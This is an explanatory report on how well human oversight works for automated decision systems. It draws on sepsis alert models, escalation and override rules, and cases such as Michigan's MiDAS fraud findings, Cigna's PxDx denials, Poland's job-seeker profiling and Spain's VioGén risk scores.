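Doctors ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner for sepsis patients when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when no one confirmed it in that time. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, but clinicians also tended to dismiss alerts for patients who lacked the usual signs, and those patients might have waited longer with any system. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers stand to earn money from TREWS.

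Another TREWS study found lower mortality. Mirugwe calls it a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, describes it as a cohort study, meaning patients were not randomly assigned. Only three of the 11 studies measured effects on care or patients. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of mortality, including simpler kinds of alert, and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used an alert. A system whose alerts are usually wrong may therefore still save lives, as long as staff respond to them and false alarms do little harm.

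### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. The study compared the two versions partly by AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a random patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a random patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The measure does not depend on a particular alert threshold. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84.

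The researchers found that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Using Emory's higher threshold at Michigan would have caught far fewer cases, and using Michigan's lower one at Emory would have sent many more false alarms. Epic recommends starting at 25 and leaves the final choice to the hospital.

At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Flags were correct more often at Oregon Health & Science University (26%) than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (20%), despite Oregon's lower specificity (88% versus 96%), because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

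The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits around Boston without showing the scores to staff. Between 2,366 and 5,832 of these patients had sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. Under the broadest definition, a threshold of 9 was best by a common statistical rule that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of its flags were correct. A hospital may not want to weight the two equally if a missed case can kill and a false alarm takes a nurse five minutes.

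Even these figures may overstate the model's performance, because most evaluations count patients. Someone with forty high scores during a long stay counts as one flag, though staff may have to deal with many more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays both ways, using a version of the model that had not been retrained for the hospitals. Counting patients, they found six false alerts for every correct one and an AUROC of 0.86. When they assessed each stay hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one and an AUROC of 0.62.

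According to Epic, 95 health care organisations used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original.

### What muting alerts achieves

Repeated alerts about the same patient are the obvious ones to cut. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one. The number of alerts fell substantially at all four health systems, but the share of correct alerts remained low. They still recommend silencing because it reduces interruptions, and suggest that hospitals use nurses or team meetings to sort correct alerts from false ones.

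Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute too, with a worse result. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, because high scores were most common in the first two hours of a stay and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12. A patient might set off a false alarm on arrival and become seriously ill six hours later without triggering a second alert, because the system was still muted.

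The simulation may overstate the harm. It seems to count a muted hour as a failure even if the first alert had already prompted a doctor to watch the patient closely. It also mutes alerts that nobody has answered. A hospital could instead mute the system only after a clinician has examined the patient and dismissed the alert, and resume alerts if the score rises sharply. Neither study measured whether staff paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main reason for having fewer of them.

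### A poor model or poor settings

When reviewers ignore a system, its owner has to decide whether to change the settings or replace the model. The first Epic model at Michigan had a problem that no threshold could fix. Its inputs for predicting sepsis included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness. When Kamran and colleagues looked only at scores from before staff had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis, the AUROC dropped to 0.47, no better than chance. At the threshold of 6, about 5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, almost the same as the share among all patients. Choosing 5 or 8 instead would have changed only the number of useless alerts at that stage. Results elsewhere have varied, and Tuttle and colleagues cite evaluations of the first version with an AUROC as high as 0.83.

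Mirugwe thinks the contrast between Epic and TREWS owes much to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS. This is plausible, and Henry and colleagues' interviews partly support it, but Mirugwe accepts that the contrast "cannot be reduced to a single cause". Besides their settings, the systems differ in their data, their definitions of sepsis and the hospitals that used them.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. Wong and colleagues ran both versions of the Epic model on the same patients, and the new one did better at every hospital and every threshold, so the difference comes from the model. Tuttle and colleagues kept the model, patients and threshold the same and changed only the muting rule, so the drop they found comes from that setting. A low positive predictive value can also occur because the problem is rare. If only 2% of cases have it, even a good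 model with sensible settings may produce mostly false flags, and the organisation has to decide whether it has the capacity to check them.

An organisation can do much of this work before any reviewer sees an alert. It can run the model silently for a few months, as Dutta and colleagues did, wait for the true outcomes, and calculate what each threshold and muting rule would have produced. Silent testing is much harder once staff rely on the system. Wong and colleagues say that silently testing both versions would have been ideal, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

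## Which cases reach a person, and with how much time

After the threshold has sorted the cases, an escalation rule determines which ones reach a person, who that person is, and when they see them. An organisation may write this rule into its software or staff manual. A rule can also develop unplanned when busy staff open some files and skip others.

### Five escalation rules

Take the agency that receives 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrong, and whose lenient threshold flags 11,400. Suppose its software refuses every flagged claim and pays the rest unless a reviewer intervenes. The agency employs two reviewers with 1,500 hours each, or 180,000 minutes in total. It could choose among five rules:

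| Who gets a review | Cases a year | Minutes per case | Errors no reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1.8 | None, in principle |
| Adverse outcomes only | 11,400 | 16 | 400 wrong claims paid |
| Uncertain cases only | 7,260 | 25 | 2,940 sound claims refused, 400 wrong claims paid |
| A random 1% | 1,000 | 180 | About 9,700 sound claims refused, 396 wrong claims paid |
| People who complain | 570 | 316 | 9,310 sound claims refused, 400 wrong claims paid |

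Under the third rule, the software automatically refuses claims above the strict threshold, and reviewers get only those between the two thresholds. The last row assumes that 5% of people whose claims are refused complain, whether or not their claims are sound.

Few people can read a file and check it against the evidence in under two minutes. If the agency reviewed everyone at that pace, every decision would have a reviewer's name on it but would get very little scrutiny, so reviewing everyone is less safe than it looks.

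Reviewing only adverse outcomes protects the people with the most to lose. But the agency has to define "adverse", and a narrow definition can exclude a reduced award, a demand for more documents or a long delay. The rule also works less well where places are limited. If an employer can interview ten people, a mistake in one applicant's favour deprives another of an interview, and a reviewer who reads only rejections may not notice the mistake.

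A random sample corrects few errors but can reveal kinds of error that the other rules miss. A reviewer who checks 500 of the agency's 88,600 unflagged claims can expect to find two or three of the 400 wrong ones, with about a one in ten chance of finding none. This gives a rough estimate of how many unflagged claims are wrong, and adding the 500 claims to the 11,400 flagged ones would cut the time for each case only from 15.8 minutes to 15.1.

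If reviewers look only at cases that draw complaints, they have over five hours for each one, because so few people complain. But people need to know that something went wrong before they can complain, and someone whom the software ranked too low for a job interview may never find out.

### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is the reviewers' total minutes divided by the number of cases they receive. For the claims the agency flags, that is about 16 minutes each at the lenient threshold and 43 at the strict one. The agency gains the extra 27 minutes per claim by flagging fewer claims, which lets 400 more wrong claims through.

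The same calculation in reverse gives the number of reviewers an organisation needs. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the agency needs 5.7 reviewers at the lenient threshold and 2.1 at the strict one.

The time budget is an upper limit because it also has to cover phone calls and written explanations. It is also a yearly average, so if a third of the flags arrived in one month, the two reviewers would have just under four minutes for each.

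Reviewers can spend more time on some cases than on others. If they could safely settle 80% of flagged cases in five minutes each, they would have almost an hour for each of the rest. This works only if a quick look shows which cases need the hour. If a reviewer sorts cases by the system's score, she is least likely to discover a wrong score in the cases she gives the least time.

### Deferral by confidence

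Some organisations automate the choice of which cases reach a person. In confidence-based deferral, the model estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate is below a minimum the organisation sets, say 95%, a person decides the case. Otherwise, the model's answer takes effect.

Deferring low-confidence cases to people is appealing because reviewers spend their time where errors are most common. Suppose a model handles 100,000 applications for a housing allowance. It decides 95,000 with an average confidence of 99.5% and defers the other 5,000, where its average confidence is 80%. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, 475 of the confident answers are wrong, as are 1,000 of its provisional answers on the deferred cases. Reviewers therefore find an error in one of every five files, compared with one in every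 200 if they reviewed the confident group. Even if they never make a mistake, they correct only 68% of the errors, because they don't see the 475 in the confident group.

Results can be worse than in the example, because a model calculates its confidence from the same data as its answer, so a fault in the data can leave the confidence high. An applicant whose income record is two years out of date may look like an ordinary applicant with that income. A faulty rule has the same effect, and a change in the population since the model was trained can too. If 1.5% of the confident answers in the example were wrong, that would be 1,425 errors, and even perfect reviewers could correct only 41% of all errors. The reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the deferred files would look the same as before.

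The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch lists as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will hand atypical cases to humans. An agency can also mistake a high score for high confidence. Most of the imaginary benefits agency's highest-scoring claims are sound, so the agency should not treat a high score as settling the case.

An organisation can limit the damage by sending reviewers a random sample of the model's high-confidence cases. It can also add triggers for review that do not depend on the model, such as a missing document, conflicting records or a person who disputes the facts.

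### Green candidates and red candidates

In recruitment, hiring managers often end up with an escalation rule their employer never adopted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on automated recruitment on 31 March 2026. The ICO had worked with more than 30 employers, all volunteers, between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

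Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. They generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people for the next stage by hand. The ICO concludes in the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

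In one ICO case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

Limited time helps explain this behaviour. Suppose a manager has five hours for 300 applications, 25 of them green. If she spends ten minutes on each green candidate, she has 50 minutes for the other 275, or about 11 seconds each, even if she is told to review everyone.

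The same process can therefore give one applicant a meaningful review and another an automated decision. A manager weighs a green candidate's score against the answers and may disagree with it, but rejects with a click a red candidate who has the same qualifications and whom the tool has misjudged. Reviewing the green candidate doesn't help the red one, and may hurt his chances if it uses up the manager's time.

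This pattern also limits which errors the employer can discover. A manager may notice that a green candidate is unsuitable and reject her, but nobody finds out that a red candidate would have been excellent, because the employer never interviews him. A single count of how often managers disagree with the tool would combine the two groups, so frequent disagreement about green candidates could hide how rarely managers disagree about red ones.

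The employers in the study volunteered, and if those with worse practices were less willing to take part, practices are worse overall than the study suggests. The ICO describes what it "frequently saw" without giving the number of employers. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

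The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, quotes government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures seem more reassuring than the recruitment study, but they cover many uses of AI besides hiring. They are also compatible with that study, since an employer whose managers read only the green applications could truthfully say that it checks outputs.

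The ICO gives employers two options. They can ensure that a person meaningfully considers every candidate, or they can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires, including a way to contest the result. For a candidate rated red, the second option may be better than a cursory human review, because he would at least know that he could ask for a person to review the decision.

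### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency allows a rare comparison between automated and partly human decisions because it made both within the same fraud system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Unanswered MiDAS questionnaires led to fraud findings. According to Government Technology, the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007. Staff took some part in other cases from that period.

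The 93% error rate for the computer's own decisions comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement". By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). This interim figure is slightly higher than the 44% that Crootof and colleagues report.

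Findings made with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as the computer's, but both error rates count only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. If an employee cleared an innocent person, that case would not appear among the 28,000. Suppose staff had started with the same mix of cases as the computer, in which 93 of every 100 accusations were false. To end with findings that were 47.5% wrong, they would have had to clear about 87 of the 93 innocent people without clearing any of the seven guilty ones. That is unlikely, so the two groups of cases probably differed from the start. For example, if people who answered the questionnaire were more likely to have an employee look at their case, the automated group would contain more people who had never heard of the accusation.

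The reasons for the reversals complicate the comparison further. In 72% of them, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned about $460 in every week, including those she claimed for. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

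An employee who followed the agency's own method would have confirmed that finding, however carefully she read the file. Confidence-based deferral also misses this kind of error, because the calculation gives a definite answer. Reviewers can correct a rule applied to the wrong person more easily than a bad rule, especially one their employer has told them to use.

A reversal in the wage cases does not always prove that the claimant was innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often failed to do, so some of the claimants may have worked while claiming. About 1,900 of the 14,454 cases with staff involvement (13%) were reversed for other reasons. The same figure for the automated cases would allow a better comparison, but the agency's announcement breaks down only the cases with staff involvement.

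Another 15% of the reversals followed new information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% it already held information that had arrived after the decision. Some employees may therefore have judged correctly from a file that was incomplete because nobody had reached the claimant or waited for the reply.

"Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a keystroke to an investigation, and the agency had reviewed only about half of these cases when it gave the figure. Staff probably prevented some false accusations, but the two percentages cannot show how many. They show that staff involvement failed to stop a great many false or unprovable accusations. In August 2015, the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions and had trained staff make them instead.

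### Batches of denials at Cigna

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna allegedly spent almost no time on the claims they denied. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial.

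ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than three weeks of full-time work for one doctor. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to the documents, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

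Cigna had a financial reason to want such a system. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, it cost less to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denied claim, so a full medical review of each would have wiped out the saving.

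Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors deny claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment of routine claims and never prevents treatment, because the review happens afterward. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides of a lawsuit outlined their case, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argued that its doctors can work efficiently because they rely on coverage policies based on published research, and that they check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

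If a policy covers a test for only five diagnoses and the bill shows a sixth, a doctor needs little time to confirm the mismatch, so the efficiency argument has some merit. But confirming it adds almost nothing to what the software has already done. A doctor's knowledge becomes useful when the patient's records contain a reason for the test that the diagnosis code leaves out, and the doctor has to open the records to find it.

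Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their main surviving claim is that Cigna breached its duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, because the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. They also rely on a California law that reserves such decisions for licensed physicians. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

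Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed on 31 March 2025. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they were the ones using PxDx. Drozd replied that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took.

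Three of the six patients also lost their remaining claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their bills. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) records a Cigna medical officer's evidence that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that these three patients had none. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. People who want to challenge an escalation rule must first prove which route their case took, and the organisation holds most of the records.

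One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the parties proposed a new timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent other patients, and written arguments would run until March 2027. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, and neither the 1.2-second figure nor Cigna's denial has yet been tested at trial. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

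### Before the decision or on appeal

Cigna also points out that its doctors do reverse some denials on appeal. An organisation that gives little time to the first decision can argue that appeals will correct mistakes and that reviewers should concentrate on the people who object.

The share of wrongful decisions corrected on appeal is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of those who win. If 20% appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 16% of wrongful decisions. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a document seen by ProPublica. A patient may reasonably decide that a bill for a few hundred dollars is not worth months of letters. Wronged patients may appeal more often than others, but unless they do so much more often, the great majority of wrongful denials will stand.

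Winning an appeal can also take persistence. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On his first appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

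People can appeal in time only if they know about the decision and understand it. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the auditor also wanted the agency to explain its accusations better.

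The consequences begin while people wait for a review. Michigan could take wages and tax refunds, and drivers who challenged Uber's automatic deactivations had already lost access to their work. By May 2017 Michigan had refunded $722,093 to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. It owed refunds in only 13% of the reversals, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. Those affected waited almost nine years for a settlement of the wider dispute, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024).

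Review before a decision takes effect avoids these losses and does not depend on anyone complaining. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical time for a person to intervene. However, such review delays decisions, including those in the many straightforward cases. If a decision is minor and easy to reverse, an organisation may do better to act at once and correct mistakes quickly.

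The one real advantage of an appeal is that the reviewer hears from the person concerned. But an organisation can get much of that benefit by contacting people before it decides. If Michigan had telephoned claimants before accusing them, it might have avoided some of the 15% of reversals that depended on new information. An agency can also decide provisionally and hold back the penalty until the person has had a fair chance to reply.

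An organisation that relies on appeals should still review some decisions that nobody appealed. People who appeal often have stronger cases than those who don't, so their success rate may exaggerate the overall error rate. That apparently did not happen in Michigan, where only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds, and the state's later review found almost the same error rate among automated findings. If the two figures cover similar cases, people who never appealed were about as likely to have been wrongly accused as those who did.

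## Override policies and the cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who has the file, enough time and a good reason to think the system is wrong still has to override it by recording a different decision. Most organisations have rules, written or unwritten, that determine how much extra work an override takes and who may question it afterwards.

### The steps of an override

Suppose software marks a claim for refusal because it counted a student loan as income, and the caseworker thinks the agency should pay. She may not be allowed to override the refusal, since the policy may reserve overrides for senior staff or allow them in only one direction. If she is allowed, she has to give her reasons by ticking a box, writing a paragraph or attaching evidence. A supervisor may also have to approve the change before it takes effect. The software logs the override under her name, so a manager who reads the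 log can trace the decision to her if it turns out to be wrong.

If she agrees with the software, she clicks once and nobody asks why.

A simple calculation shows how this can affect her decisions. Let q be the chance, in her own estimate, that the system is wrong. Getting the decision right is worth 10 points to her. Writing up an override costs her 2 points in effort, and overriding an output that turns out to be correct costs her 5 points in blame. Agreeing with a wrong output costs her no blame, because the software made the same mistake. Then:

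value of overriding = 10q − 5(1 − q) − 2

value of agreeing = 10(1 − q)

She benefits from overriding only if q is above 68%. She therefore approves every output she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong, even though she is conscientious and has read the file. Without the effort and the blame, she would override whenever she thought the system was more likely wrong than right. If the agency required equally detailed reasons for agreeing, the threshold would fall to 60%, and if it also blamed her equally for approving a wrong output, the threshold would fall to 50%. The points are invented, but any extra burden that falls only on overrides pushes the threshold above 50%.

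Writing a reason makes the caseworker check her own thinking, and collected reasons can show developers where the system fails. These are good arguments for asking for reasons, but they apply to agreement too. If the agency asks only caseworkers who disagree with the system, it learns nothing about why the others approved.

Managers can further discourage staff from overriding an algorithm through targets or fear. The American care-management company naviHealth reportedly told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, notes that people may leave an output alone because they worry about what will happen if they override it and the system later proves right.

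### The Home Office's accept button

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do about migrants who may face removal. In November 2024 the Guardian described the tool's training manual, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons. They can accept one without explanation by pressing a button and confirming that other Home Office systems are up to date.

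If explaining a rejection takes ten minutes, an official who rejects five recommendations in a day spends 50 minutes on explanations, while one who accepts them all spends none. The rule also affects the migrant, whose lawyer will find no human reasoning on file to challenge if the official accepted the recommendation without explanation.

The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules and that officials review every recommendation and reject some. No rejection rate appears to be public, so the manual shows the direction of the rule's influence on officials but not its size.

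### Poland's job seekers

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and in practice they were offered almost nothing. Nobody could appeal against a profile, so only the job centre counsellor could readily correct one.

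In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe software that took eight answers from existing records and had the counsellor fill in the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could change the resulting profile, but had to type a justification. The ministry could see every change, and a warning highlighted in green reminded counsellors that the system recorded each one.

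Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles in the early period, and the share later stayed below 4%. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people, so at the early rate a counsellor would change one or two profiles in a caseload. Just under half of the counsellors (49.3%) had ever changed a profile.

Staff at Polish job centres rarely overrode the profiling software, even though many centres were dissatisfied with it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason for the few overrides. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, so spending five minutes typing a justification would have nearly doubled the time for that person. Staff also feared what their supervisors would do if someone later questioned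 a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they themselves feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

The ministry's training materials said counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This reason is more useful to a counsellor who suspects a job seeker of cheating than to one who thinks the software has been unfair to an honest person. The ministry had also adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people, and later 70%, in the second profile. A counsellor who moved someone to a different profile was therefore departing from a plan for distributing money as well as from an assessment of that person.

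Yet the 0.58% figure understates counsellors' influence. Homelessness was not among the 22 obstacles to finding work listed in the questionnaire. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she might tick "too much competition" for a homeless person instead. Some made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later study of the same system, again found staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

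A workaround can help someone whose circumstances don't fit the form. But it leaves no record of the reason, and job seekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked for them. By making open disagreement burdensome, the ministry encouraged its staff to use their discretion in ways that neither the ministry nor the job seeker could check. Much research on oversight has focused on automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, uses the Polish case to argue that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology matter too.

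Poland's constitutional court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which personal data it could use, not because of the low override rate. The government abolished the system the following year.

### Spain's police risk scores

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a partner or former partner who has reported him. The auditing group Eticas examined the system without access to its code or data. Its *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how an officer filled in a form with 35 risk indicators and the software assigned one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The officer could raise the level but not lower it.

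This is a reasonable rule if the worst mistake is to leave a woman in danger without protection. But an officer who can see that a score is too high cannot lower it, so police time goes to that case instead of another. Raising a score also adds work. Police had to reassess a low-risk case every 60 days, a medium-risk case every 30 days and a high-risk case within seven. Moving a woman from low to medium therefore adds about six reassessments a year, and moving her from medium to high adds about 40 more. At a busy station, that extra work can discourage officers from raising scores even when the rules allow it.

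Officers left the score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) seems to have done the same. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes a similar figure to officials, who may have been repeating the old one. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is a claim about officers rather than cases. In Poland, counsellors left more than 99% of profiles unchanged, but only about half of the counsellors had never changed one.

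If officers could raise scores but not lower them at the time of the 2014 study, they raised about one in 20. That is almost nine times the early Polish rate, but still few if many scores were too low, and there is some evidence that they were. About 8% of the women VioGén placed at negligible risk reported further harm, as did 14% of those at low risk. The New York Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

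Despite the last figure, the scores did carry information. Between 2015 and 2021 the two lowest levels held between 87% and 94% of active cases, so women at those levels were killed less often, relative to their numbers, than women at higher ones. Killings are also so rare (at least 247 since 2007, in a system with more than 670,000 cases by early 2022) that even an excellent officer could seldom have predicted one. Nobody has published how many of the 55 files contained something that should have led an officer to raise the score.

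Spain has since changed the system. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets the new protocol, and The New York Times reported the reform in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). According to Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, the reform removed the lowest risk level, required police to collect more information about the woman's circumstances and introduced personal protection plans. In 2021 the lowest level held 45% of active cases. Removing it starts women who would have been placed there at a higher level without requiring an officer to override the system, which is probably more reliable than urging officers to disagree more often. Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform gives officers more room for judgement, but still relies on the 95% figure from the old system.

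### When an override improves a decision

So far it may look as if more overrides would always be better. That depends on how well reviewers choose them.

Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrides 50 at random. On average, she corrects five mistakes and spoils 45 correct decisions, leaving 860 right. To improve the total, she has to pick cases in which the system is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only a tenth of cases overall. If it is wrong in 60% of the cases she picks, she corrects 30 and spoils 20, and the total rises to 910.

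The break-even point for overturning a refusal is lower if wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one. If it does four times as much harm, overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%. Because of her agency's override policy, the caseworker in the earlier example waits until she is 68% sure, so she lets refusals stand when the chance that they are wrong is between 20% and 68%.

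*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds little evidence to support them. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies ask. Three sets of field studies examine this more closely, in professionals making real decisions.

### Child-welfare screeners in Pittsburgh

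Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a tool that gives a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time after the county introduced the tool in 2016, it miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores without knowing it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. The tool moved staff's decisions closer to the scores, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

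The likely explanation is that staff heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so a fault in how the software counted earlier reports did not affect what they knew. "Wrong" here means different from the score the model would have given with correct inputs. The study therefore shows that people can notice some corrupted scores, but not that they can outperform a model that is working properly.

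A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared staff decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. Staff decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits.

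### Judges in Kentucky

Kentucky's experience was less encouraging. In 2011 the state made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default became release without a cash payment, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences by people awaiting trial also rose, so the judges who resisted the default were not obviously wrong about the risk.

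Judges had to explain their departures and still made a great many, which seems to contradict the argument that requiring reasons discourages overrides. But the other consequences of overriding were different for them. A brief reason takes little effort to write, and a judge has no line manager who reads a log of overrides. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge may be in the newspapers, while hardly anyone hears of a defendant who was jailed unnecessarily. For a nervous judge, it was therefore safer to override a recommendation to release than to follow it.

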